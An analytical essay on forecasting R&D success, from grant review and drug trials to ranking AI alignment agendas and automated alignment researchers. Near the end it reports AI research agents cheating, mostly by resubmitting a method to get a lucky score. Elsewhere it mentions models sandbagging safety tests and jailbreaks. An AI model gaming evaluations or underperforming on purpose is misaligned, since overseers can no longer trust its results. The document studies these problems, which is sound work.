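Language models can work directly from a proposal's text, so nobody has to turn it into ratings first. But they are unusually hard to test on past projects, because their training data may include reports, written before the training cut-off date, of how those projects turned out. If a model correctly predicts 60% of the outcomes it hasn't memorized, but has memorized the outcomes of a fifth of the projects, it will score 68% (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60%).

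*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on predicting which founders would succeed. The base rate was 1.9%. Companies chosen by top-tier venture firms succeeded at 2.9 times that rate, or about 5.5% of the time, and founders chosen by one of the models, DeepSeek-V3, succeeded at more than six times the base rate, or over 11%. The test was designed to protect founders' privacy, which should make it harder for a model to recognise them, but a distinctive career may still identify a famous founder. The comparison also favours the models because a venture firm can only invest in companies that will take its money. *YC Bench* (2026) is a live benchmark for start-ups from the Y Combinator programme, so models cannot rely on recognising founders whose outcomes are already known, provided they make their forecasts before the results are in.

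Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't reliably work. In one test in *ExAnte* (2025), about 87% of GPT-4o's answers relied on later knowledge without such an instruction. On a set of questions, instructions greatly reduced the problem for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Gemini Pro's rate stayed around 90% under most conditions. Limiting a model's search to documents from before the decision can also fail because, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) points out, documents often carry the wrong date. When models ranked stocks in *TEMPO* (2026), a strict date filter still let through news about later prices.

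*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains why comparing a model's accuracy on questions resolved before and after its training cut-off can be a misleading test for leakage. A model has more legitimate information about some periods than others, so its accuracy would vary with the date even without leakage. The paper therefore tries to estimate how much of the difference comes from remembered outcomes.

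Clinical trials pose a further problem because public registries update their entries while a trial is running, for example by replacing the planned number of patients with the actual number. A fair test of a language model would need trials that reported results after the model's training cut-off, and the registry entries as they stood when those trials began.

### Language models and the results of AI experiments

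Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took more precautions than most studies. They gave a model descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways to get round a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which would do better on a set of standard tests. The correct answer was the idea that had won on more of these tests in a published paper. They trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs and tested it on 1,585 newer ones. At least one idea in each test pair appeared after the model's cut-off date of 1 June 2024, and the system could search only for papers from before that date.

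The fine-tuned system chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 before the extra training. GPT-4.1 should have done better than that if it had memorized the results, so large-scale recall seems unlikely. Smaller leaks are possible. Another language model wrote the descriptions from papers that contained the results, and its wording could hint at the winner even though it was instructed to leave the results out. Authors also revise papers after first posting them, so a paper that passes the date filter may contain later results.

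Wen and colleagues asked models about each pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and counted the answer as wrong if the model changed its choice. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. An untrained model scored 52%, which suggests that it did better than guessing, although Wen and colleagues say that untrained models did not.

Twenty-five specialists in language processing judged 45 of the harder pairs, with five specialists for each pair. Their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). If the two sets of errors were independent, the difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors, so this is weak evidence that the system is better. The specialists spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, much less than a funder would want reviewers to spend on an expensive project.

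Pooling these specialists' judgments did little to improve accuracy. If each had been right 60% of the time and their errors had been independent, the majority of five would have been right 68% of the time. Each specialist agreed with the majority on 75% of pairs, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random. Using only the best specialist on each topic raised accuracy to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues chose these specialists by their scores on the same pairs. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing at random would average 69%.

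The system also relied somewhat on superficial features, though it still did well when the losing idea had them. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest 500 features, such as being more specialised, that distinguished the ideas the system predicted would win from those it predicted would lose. They kept the 289 that the winning idea had in 25% to 75% of the test pairs. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had the feature and 68.5% of the time when the losing idea had it.

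*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat much larger ones at a similar task. Its outcomes come from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by their test results. Like Wen and colleagues' main test, its test leaves out most ideas that failed and were never published. Such tests are also getting harder to repeat, because any newer model may have been trained on the papers that contain the answers.

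Wen and colleagues therefore ran a small test on unpublished ideas. Other researchers had carried out 35 new projects, about half of them proposed by an AI system, and had not released the results. Excluding ties, Wen and colleagues' forecasting system correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat the standard method in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Tossing a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the standard method won, so we can't tell how accurate it would have been to always predict that the new idea would lose. Reliably distinguishing 64% accuracy from guessing would take about 100 such projects, or more than 10,000 hours of researchers' work at the average of 103 hours per project.

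## What slow or missing feedback does to expert judgment

People who judge R&D projects often wait years to learn how their choices turned out, and they rarely learn how the rejected projects would have done. Whether they can become good judges under these conditions depends on how people acquire judgment.

### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in professional judgment for much of his career, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts who make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree when they began working together, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for experience to produce skill. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and people must have enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision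 Making*, write that there has been a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specific conditions.

Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but interviewers worked out which signs they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Feedback can't create skill when there are no such signs to learn. Stock traders also get quick, clear feedback, but they can learn little from it because share prices already reflect any public information that would help to predict them.

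*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) reviewed evidence on many professions. Livestock judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters showed expertise, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Experts tended to do well when they judged stable objects, repeated the same task often and found out whether they were right, and badly when they had to predict what people would do. Reviewers of R&D projects have more in common with admissions officers than with grain inspectors, because each project is new and its success depends on the people who run it.

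These features tend to occur together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback. Researchers also judged professions by different standards. Kahneman and Klein point out that people who study skilled performance usually compare experts with their colleagues, while sceptics compare them with the best available formula. A clinical psychologist who does worse than a formula may still do much better than a novice.

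The same person can also be good at one task and poor at another. An auditor may be reliable at checking unpaid invoices but bad at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think this makes professionals overconfident, because they get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks but little on long-term judgments. A grant reviewer, for example, might soon hear whether colleagues agree with her criticism of a method but never learn whether the project would have worked.

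### When feedback misleads

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings with accurate, reliable feedback "kind" and those with absent or biased feedback "wicked". His example of a kind setting is weather forecasting, according to the blog post *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015). Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of a wicked setting, in which an early 20th-century physician had hunches about which patients on his ward would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

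Funding a project can distort the evidence in a similar way, because the money helps the project succeed. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarise their 1978 formal model of how people become confident in poor judgment. Judges in the model see outcomes only for the cases they accept. Their success rate depends on their judgment, but also on the base rate, how selective they are and any help that acceptance gives, so a judge can build up a good record without being accurate.

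Suppose a panel receives 100 proposals and funds 20 of them at random. Without funding, 40% of the proposals would succeed, and funding raises that rate by 20 percentage points.

| | Proposals | Success rate | Successes | Does the panel see the outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 20 | 60% | 12 | Yes |
| Rejected | 80 | 40% | 32 | No |

The panel sees 12 of its 20 projects succeed. Eight of them would have succeeded without the funding, which is the number random choice would produce, and the other four succeeded because of it. If the panel knows that a 40% success rate is normal, it will probably still conclude that it chose well. After ten such rounds, it would have seen about 120 successes in 200 projects and would be more confident but no better at choosing.

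Tracking the rejected proposals would not solve the problem. If the panel had chosen at random and funding helped projects succeed, its choices would still have an AUC of 0.56. To measure its judgment, the panel would have to fund some of the proposals it had rejected. If 60% of those succeeded, the same rate as its original picks, its choices had added nothing. If funding had no effect and the panel had picked well, only 35% of the rejected proposals (28 of 80) would succeed. By the usual sample-size formula, distinguishing 35% from 60% reliably would take about 30 of these extra awards, more than the panel's whole budget for one round.

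Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter with the same problem. He thinks he can tell which customers will tip well, so he gives them better service. They do tip well, but that may be because of the service. He could test his judgment by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he doesn't, but if his judgment is sound, the experiment will cost him money.

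A judge's record also improves when the judge accepts a smaller share of projects, even if their judgment doesn't. For example, a judge might have a validity of 0.2 and face a base rate of 40%, with scores and quality jointly normal. About 46% of the accepted projects will succeed if the judge accepts half of all projects, and about 56% if the judge accepts one in twenty.

People can also be confident without feedback, or despite feedback that their judgments are poor. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* found that people would rather base a prediction on an interview with random answers than have no interview. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure about each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

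### How feedback differs between fields

R&D judges in different fields get very different feedback.

| Field | Typical delay | Outcomes the judges can see | How clear the outcome is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention evaluation in Canada | About 1.5 years until an idea reaches the market | A few, from newspaper articles | Clear, but analysts seldom heard it |
| Research grants | Five years or more for papers and citations | Mostly those of funded projects | Disputed |
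| Drug trials | Often several years; about four for fevipiprant's Phase III | Only those of drugs that go ahead | Usually clear |
| Venture capital | About ten years for a whole fund | Full results only for companies the firm backed | Clear once the firm sells its stake, estimated before then |

The Canadian analysts probably had the least complete feedback. Åstebro and Koehler call it "biased and spotty" because the program learned about past ideas mainly from newspaper articles its staff happened to find. Newspapers presumably wrote more about inventions that sold than about those that didn't.

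Better feedback did not always go with better ranking. The drug forecasters had the best feedback and the Canadian analysts the worst, but the analysts' AUC in 1989–93 was 0.81, compared with 0.76 for clinical investigators forecasting their own results and roughly 0.6 for NIH panels and several groups of investors. The analysts' ranking also got worse as the program gained experience. Their AUC fell to about 0.60 in 1994–2001, when the program first saw figures on outcomes, even though the same senior analyst worked there from 1981 to 2000 and trained all the others.

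The fields differ in more than feedback, so this doesn't show that feedback is useless. The analysts judged every idea that inventors paid to submit, including some with obvious flaws, while investors mostly chose among companies that were harder to tell apart. The same skill produces a higher AUC when the projects are easier to tell apart.

The investigators who forecast their own trials were most wrong about completion dates, even though feedback on those is about as clear as feedback gets. An investigator who has run a trial before knows for certain whether it finished on time. Each of them may have run too few trials to learn much, or may have had reasons to promise an early finish. Practice with immediate feedback also didn't measurably help the cancer experts that Doussau and colleagues trained, but five practice trials is very little. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess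 masters need 10,000 hours of practice.

The Canadian analysts could rank ideas without much feedback partly because their environment had usable cues. A formula with just four of their criteria ranked ideas about as well as they did. They could also use what other people had learned, since most were engineers and their criteria came from earlier research. Similarly, researchers turned the signs that experienced nurses used into a training programme, so new nurses could learn them without discovering each one from their own patients.

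### Why missing feedback should hurt calibration more

Missing feedback should damage calibration more than ranking, as Åstebro and Koehler predicted for the Canadian analysts. An engineer can tell without sales data that an invention that can't work has worse prospects than one that can, but would need a count of past outcomes to know whether 10% or 30% of workable inventions reach the market. Åstebro and Koehler's data test this prediction only weakly, because the analysts never stated probabilities.

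Results from other fields only partly fit the prediction. As expected, clinical investigators ranked their own trials fairly well but were overconfident. In one test, however, oncologists forecasting other people's trials ranked them poorly but were not overconfident. The oncologists may have learned the overall success rate from reading many published trials, a form of feedback that doesn't depend on their own forecasts.

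Reviewers who see outcomes only for accepted proposals can become well calibrated without being able to rank proposals. A panel that funded proposals at random could learn from its records that 60% of its projects succeed. If it then gave every new award a 60% chance, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance. The panel would be wrong to think that the proposals it rejected would have done worse with the same money.

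People are also slow to learn from experience to use a base rate. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020, *Mental Models and Learning*) gave people a simple forecasting problem in the laboratory, and most neglected the base rate at first. After 200 rounds of feedback, they had only partly corrected the mistake. A panel that makes 20 awards a year would need ten years to see 200 outcomes, and those outcomes would be less clear than those in the laboratory.

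A funder can speed up reviewers' learning by calculating past success rates and sharing them. It can also tell reviewers how strongly each criterion has been related to success. Åstebro and Koehler cite earlier research in which this second kind of feedback improved predictions most. Either way, someone must trace the outcomes of past projects, including those that did badly.

### Forecasts that take decades to check

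Some forecasts take so long to resolve that no one can get much practice at them. Much of the evidence on these comes from politics. In a study published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the specialists, because they think such forecasts have practically no valid cues. They point out that the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and that nobody could have predicted the sex of those eggs.

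Experts can sometimes forecast slow-changing things well, even decades ahead. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. For nuclear weapons, specialists' 25-year forecasts had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.89 for generalists, and the specialists' advantage was larger over longer periods. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, which were harder for everyone, with an AUC of 0.86 even at five years.

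Forecasters can't learn much from 25-year forecasts in a single career, so these specialists must have got their knowledge in some other way. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the questions were fairly easy and the forecasters unusually good.

The AUC can be very high when most cases are obvious. Suppose that five of 100 countries acquire nuclear weapons, and that a forecaster can identify 80 countries with no interest in them but can only guess at random among the other 20. The forecaster's AUC would be (80 + 0.5 × 15) ÷ 95, or 0.92, but only 0.5 among the 20 serious candidates. A funder choosing among strong proposals mostly faces serious candidates, so it can't expect AUCs like those in the nuclear study. The 0.97 also depends on a handful of cases, because few countries have acquired nuclear weapons since 1988.

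Many older forecasts are hard to score. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives two reasons. Many forecasts are too imprecise to be clearly right or wrong, and the data needed to check them may be secret, unreliable or no longer collected. Even a forecast with exact numbers can be ambiguous. One from 1980 predicted that the world's population would grow by 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was 4% too high for the total but about 12% too high for the growth. It gave no margin of error, so anyone scoring it decades later has to choose the standard for success.

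### Substitutes for outcomes

When an outcome will be known too late or never, an organiser can score forecasters against other forecasters' predictions. In reciprocal scoring, each forecaster predicts the median forecast of a separate group and scores better the closer they come. If the groups can't communicate and each expects the other to reason well, a good way to predict the other group's answer is to work out the true one.

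The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards errors that everyone shares. The cancer researchers who forecast the mouse replications were, as a group, far too optimistic, so one who correctly expected failure and answered 5% would have got a terrible score.

The choice of comparison group also matters if groups disagree. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and skilled generalist forecasters about threats to humanity's survival. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from artificial intelligence. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but four months of discussion didn't change either group's views much. A specialist scored against the generalists' answers would therefore do best by giving those answers, whatever she believed.

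Another substitute is to test forecasters on earlier milestones. This gives them real outcomes to learn from, but a person can be good at short-term forecasts and bad at long-term ones. The milestone may also be a poor predictor of the final result, as with the stroke drugs that worked in animals and failed in patients.

Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, an exercise Klein developed for teams about to commit to a plan. The team members imagine that the plan has failed disastrously and take two minutes to write down why. People think of more criticisms when they treat failure as certain, and the exercise makes it easier to voice doubts that a committed team tends to suppress. But it can't show which doubts are justified or how likely the project is to fail.

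Organisations can also rely on reputation. Researchers who study skilled professionals often identify experts by asking their colleagues. This works reasonably well for fire captains, because other firefighters can see how far a fire spread. A grant reviewer's colleagues usually can't see whether the proposals she rejected would have succeeded, so they may judge her by how confident she sounds. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is, so a reviewer with several weak, overlapping pieces of evidence can sound very confident and persuade others.

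## Ranking alignment research agendas

An alignment research agenda is a sustained line of research meant to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Funders have to choose among many agendas, which differ greatly in how soon anyone can tell whether they are working.

Some researchers try to train AI models out of known faults, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Standard tests already exist for these faults, so a researcher can retrain a small model and see the effect the same day. Others study sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features that people may be able to interpret. It takes longer to find out whether those features are useful. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a report in which a Google DeepMind team described negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical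 tasks and gave the work lower priority.

Feedback is slowest for scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes as the problem of aligning models that are smarter than people. Researchers can study a stand-in for this problem now. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. These experiments give quick results, but they can't show whether the same methods will work when people supervise a model far more capable than themselves.

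### Delivery and safety benefit

A reviewer who ranks these agendas has to judge both delivery and safety benefit. Delivery is how much of its intended result an agenda produces. Safety benefit is how much that result would reduce the danger from much more capable AI systems.

Researchers often learn within months whether a project has delivered, but they may learn nothing about its safety benefit until people already depend on the result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes two ways for an alignment programme to fail. Researchers may find no solution and know it, or they may find a convincing solution that contains errors nobody has noticed. In the second case, delivery looks excellent and everyone is wrongly confident. The paper is about research done by AI agents, but human researchers can also make errors that their reviewers miss.

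This has a large effect on how well a ranking can work. Suppose an agenda's value is its delivery multiplied by its safety benefit, so that

log value = log delivery + log benefit.

Suppose also that log delivery has a standard deviation of 1, log benefit has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are unrelated. If reviewers' scores correlate at 0.4 with log delivery and at 0 with log benefit, their correlation with log value is

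(0.4 × 1 + 0 × 2) ÷ √(1² + 2²) = 0.4 ÷ 2.24 = 0.18.

A funder that checked only whether its projects delivered would measure the 0.4 and think its reviewers were fairly good. The table shows what would happen if the reviewers improved.

| Correlation of scores with log delivery | Correlation of scores with log benefit | Correlation of scores with log value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 |
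| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.54 |

A slight ability to predict safety benefit is worth as much as doubling an already useful ability to predict delivery.

These numbers assume a value for how much safety benefit varies between agendas, which nobody has measured. If benefit varied only as much as delivery, the 0.18 would rise to 0.28. It would fall if agendas that are easier to complete tend to matter less, because scores that track delivery would then favour agendas with little benefit. With a correlation of −0.5 between log delivery and log benefit, and reviewers who can judge only delivery, the scores would not predict value. The formula also leaves out agendas that do harm, for example by making people trust an unsafe system, because a negative value has no logarithm.

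There are several reasons to expect experts to do worse here than in grant review or drug development. They disagree about what counts as success, nobody knows how often agendas succeed, many qualified reviewers have committed their careers to one agenda, and AI systems change during the research. But alignment researchers also have advantages over drug developers, because they can often run an experiment in hours, repeat it cheaply and try a method on current models before anyone relies on it.

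No published study seems to have compared experts' rankings of alignment agendas with what the agendas later achieved. The nearest evidence comes from surveys, grant-makers' records and experiments on AI research ideas.

### What surveys of research priorities measure

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Specialists rated each area's importance, which is close to safety benefit, and its tractability, which is close to delivery. The importance rating was how far they agreed that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability rating was how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Both scales ran from 1 to 5,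 and O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score.

The highest score, 21.25, went to research on how new abilities emerge as models grow. Monitoring AI agents and testing for dangerous capabilities also ranked near the top. But the 53 respondents made only 546 assessments, or about five per area, and the top area's perfect importance rating came from three people. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, the area would have dropped to third place, and an answer of 3 would have moved it out of the top five. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the results as directional.

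Multiplying ratings from 1 to 5 also limits how much importance can affect the ranking. If solving one problem would prevent a hundred times as much harm as solving another, their importance ratings can still differ by at most a factor of five. Tractability then has too much influence.

The survey gives some support to the worry that important agendas are harder to complete. Eight areas scored high on importance but not on tractability, including eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by the AI security company Irregular, likewise reports that many of the most important priorities rank among the hardest to carry out. Neither result shows that importance and tractability are negatively correlated across all areas. The two-year limit in O'Brien and colleagues' question also made slow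 agendas look less tractable than they would with more time and money.

O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who had written key publications in each area, and encouraged respondents to rate only areas they knew. The ratings therefore draw on expertise, but the people judging an area often work on it. Different people also judged different areas, so an area could rank highly because its specialists rated it generously.

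It is unclear whether such commitment raises or lowers ratings. Cancer researchers who were closer to the subject were more optimistic, but medical-school reviewers who were closer to the subject gave harsher scores. A funder could test the effect by asking both people who work on each alignment agenda and people who don't to rate it, but this would not show which group was right.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which placed it tenth of 14, below advocacy and policy work. O'Brien and colleagues asked only about technical areas, so the two results are compatible. Attendees may also have thought technical research was valuable but already well funded.

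Attendees' priorities depended partly on another forecast that nobody can check yet. Those who expected AI to be able to do over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected this later leaned towards spending less. Attendees also still disagreed about how well alignment research was going.

One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views, and guessed that this group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The commenter added that widely read memos before the event had promoted one of the top-ranked priorities. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Even if the memos had no influence, 59 people who share assumptions can agree for the same mistaken reason.

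Disagreement over what counts as success could make rankings hard to score even decades later. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites work by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers trying to prevent an AI takeover and researchers trying to make AI behave responsibly in society mostly cite work from their own group. This shows that the two communities are separate, but not that their aims conflict. The paper also raises the question of whether making models more aware of their situation, which may prevent some careless mistakes, would help them deliberately underperform on safety tests. If so, reviewers could disagree about whether greater awareness is progress or a setback.

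Drug developers face a milder version of this problem. At Novartis's asthma workshop, the chance of success also depended on the target, but everyone could check the trial result against each target. Alignment reviewers could likewise check whether a project delivered if they agreed on a target before the work began.

### What grant-makers know about their own forecasts

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has the best published record of forecasts by a funder of AI safety work. Its staff can attach predictions to each grant they recommend, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will reach a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 as true or false. The Brier score was 0.217. About half of the predicted events happened, and forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

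Prieto puts the gain from discrimination at 0.037. The same three-part split used for the clinical investigators then gives a loss from miscalibration of only about 0.217 − 0.25 + 0.037 = 0.004. If the forecasts were well calibrated and roughly bell-shaped, a gain of 0.037 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.72. The staff ranked events almost as well as the investigators ranked their trials (AUC 0.76) and were much better calibrated.

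They did badly when they were nearly certain. Of the eight events to which they gave more than a 90% chance, only slightly more than half happened. That is a small sample, but if each event had really had a 95% chance, the probability of five or fewer happening would have been less than 1%.

This is encouraging evidence that grant-makers can give sensible probabilities, but it may overstate how well they do so. The staff chose what to predict and usually scored their own predictions. Of the predictions that were due, they had scored only 55% as true or false. As with the investigators' trials, some of the AUC may also come from knowing which kinds of event are more likely.

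The record also covers all of the organisation's work, including farm animal welfare and vaccines. Prieto's examples concern hiring, milestones, renewals and whether a trusted expert would think well of the work, so they are forecasts of delivery or of other people's opinions. None is about whether a piece of alignment research would make a much more capable system safer. Only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead.

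Records are thinner at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched for public information about 23 of its grants at least two years after the fund made them.

| Outcome, as Sempere judged it | Grants | Share of funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
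| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. The share would be 74% if the six grants with little information all did too. Those six are not necessarily failures, because when Sempere followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

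These figures don't provide a base rate for alignment agendas. The grants included a community centre in Moscow as well as research, and Sempere categorised each project by how it compared with what people had expected of it. A project could exceed low expectations and still achieve little. Sempere also had to judge those expectations in hindsight.

One of the grants gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made after the grant averaged 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Sempere noted that the grant's benefit probably depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, or change society more widely, which is hard to measure.

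### Ratings of AI research ideas before and after the work

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested more directly whether experts can judge AI research ideas in advance. The study used ideas that experts had already rated, some written by human researchers and others by an AI system. Each of 43 recruited researchers chose a topic and received a random idea from it to carry out, so they couldn't pick the most promising ones. They spent 103 hours on average and weren't allowed to change the core method. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing whether a human or the AI had proposed the ideas.

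All 43 ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, and six were about safety. Si and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas (19) | AI ideas (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Average overall score before the work | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Average overall score after the work | 3.97 | 3.41 |
| Average effectiveness score before the work | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Average effectiveness score after the work | 4.78 | 4.13 |
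| Correlation between overall scores before and after | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| Correlation between effectiveness scores before and after | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Before the projects were carried out, reviewers clearly preferred the AI system's ideas to the human ones. Afterwards, the AI system's ideas scored lower, although the difference could be due to chance when each project is counted once. A funder who relied on the early ratings would have favoured the AI system's ideas without getting better results.

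The early ratings also did little to separate better ideas from worse ones within each group. Averaged over both groups, the correlation between overall scores before and after the work is about 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.33). This rules out very good foresight, but both sets of scores are noisy enough that useful foresight remains possible. If each had a reliability of 0.5, the lowest figure among the Norwegian grant funders, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as only 0.20, well inside the interval.

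The reviewers' comments suggest one reason for the weak relationship. Before the work was done, many of them assumed the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. One wrote that the outcome was hard to predict and that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. After the work was done, reviewers could see whether the method had beaten the alternatives. They also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs that almost nobody had mentioned earlier.

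A reviewer who rates only how good a project would be if it worked leaves out its chance of success. Separate ratings for the chance and value of success would at least make that omission visible. But Si and colleagues asked for an effectiveness score, and its correlation with the later score was also low, so separate questions alone may not improve the forecasts.

The study also gives a small example of how quickly AI systems change. Participants made 22 changes to the models used in the 43 projects, sometimes because the proposal named an outdated one. Replacing a model is easy in a three-month project, but over a ten-year agenda, new systems may work so differently that the original method no longer applies.

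### When experiments are fast and cheap

Fast experiments can reduce the need to predict which ideas will work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that propose a training method, try it on a small model and use the result to choose the next method. Each try took about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

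For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

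For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each proposal and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

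Much of this advantage could come from the number of attempts. For each fault, the agents' best result came from roughly 150 attempts, and the human researchers' came from about four. If every attempt had been equally likely to be the best, the agents would still have won on all seven faults about 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues also say that this wasn't a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't improve their ideas.

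The human proposals are more informative about foresight. For three of the seven faults, no human proposal scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The researchers had all published on at least one of the ten faults and presumably proposed methods they thought would work. They never stated probabilities, so the study can't measure their calibration, and its strict scoring rule counted partial successes as zero. Still, the results suggest that experts can't reliably pick a working method at the first attempt, even for a well-defined problem with existing tests.

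The starting idea didn't seem to matter much either. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs with a human proposal and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents could drop the human idea after a fair try, so this doesn't show that all the ideas were equally good. But it suggests that when a test takes half an hour, a funder gains more from testing many ideas than from ranking them carefully. Funders can test novel methods, which grant reviewers may mark down, in the same way. When Chen and colleagues made agents propose more novel methods for two faults, results in a later safety test were much better for one fault and worse for the other.

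### How far early tests reach

Cheap tests help a funder choose agendas only if their results predict performance outside the tests. Chen and colleagues found that, for all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in Petri, a tool that simulates longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Methods that agents developed against only one benchmark did not generalise well.

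This is the best available evidence that early results can help predict safety benefit, but it covers only a short extrapolation. The small models had about two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so even the larger ones were far from the most capable systems. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

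They also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher. After about 60 hours, the model's safety score in Petri was 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that same score, so this part of the study has no independent test of the result.

Repeated testing can make a method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the AI agent had resubmitted the same method to get a lucky score. Honest researchers who test 150 methods and report the best score will also overstate how good that method is, because of the optimizer's curse. Testing the best method on new benchmarks corrects for luck but won't reveal a fault that no benchmark covers. Chen and colleagues list unknown faults among the main ways their approach could fail, along with faults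 that appear only after an agent has worked for days.

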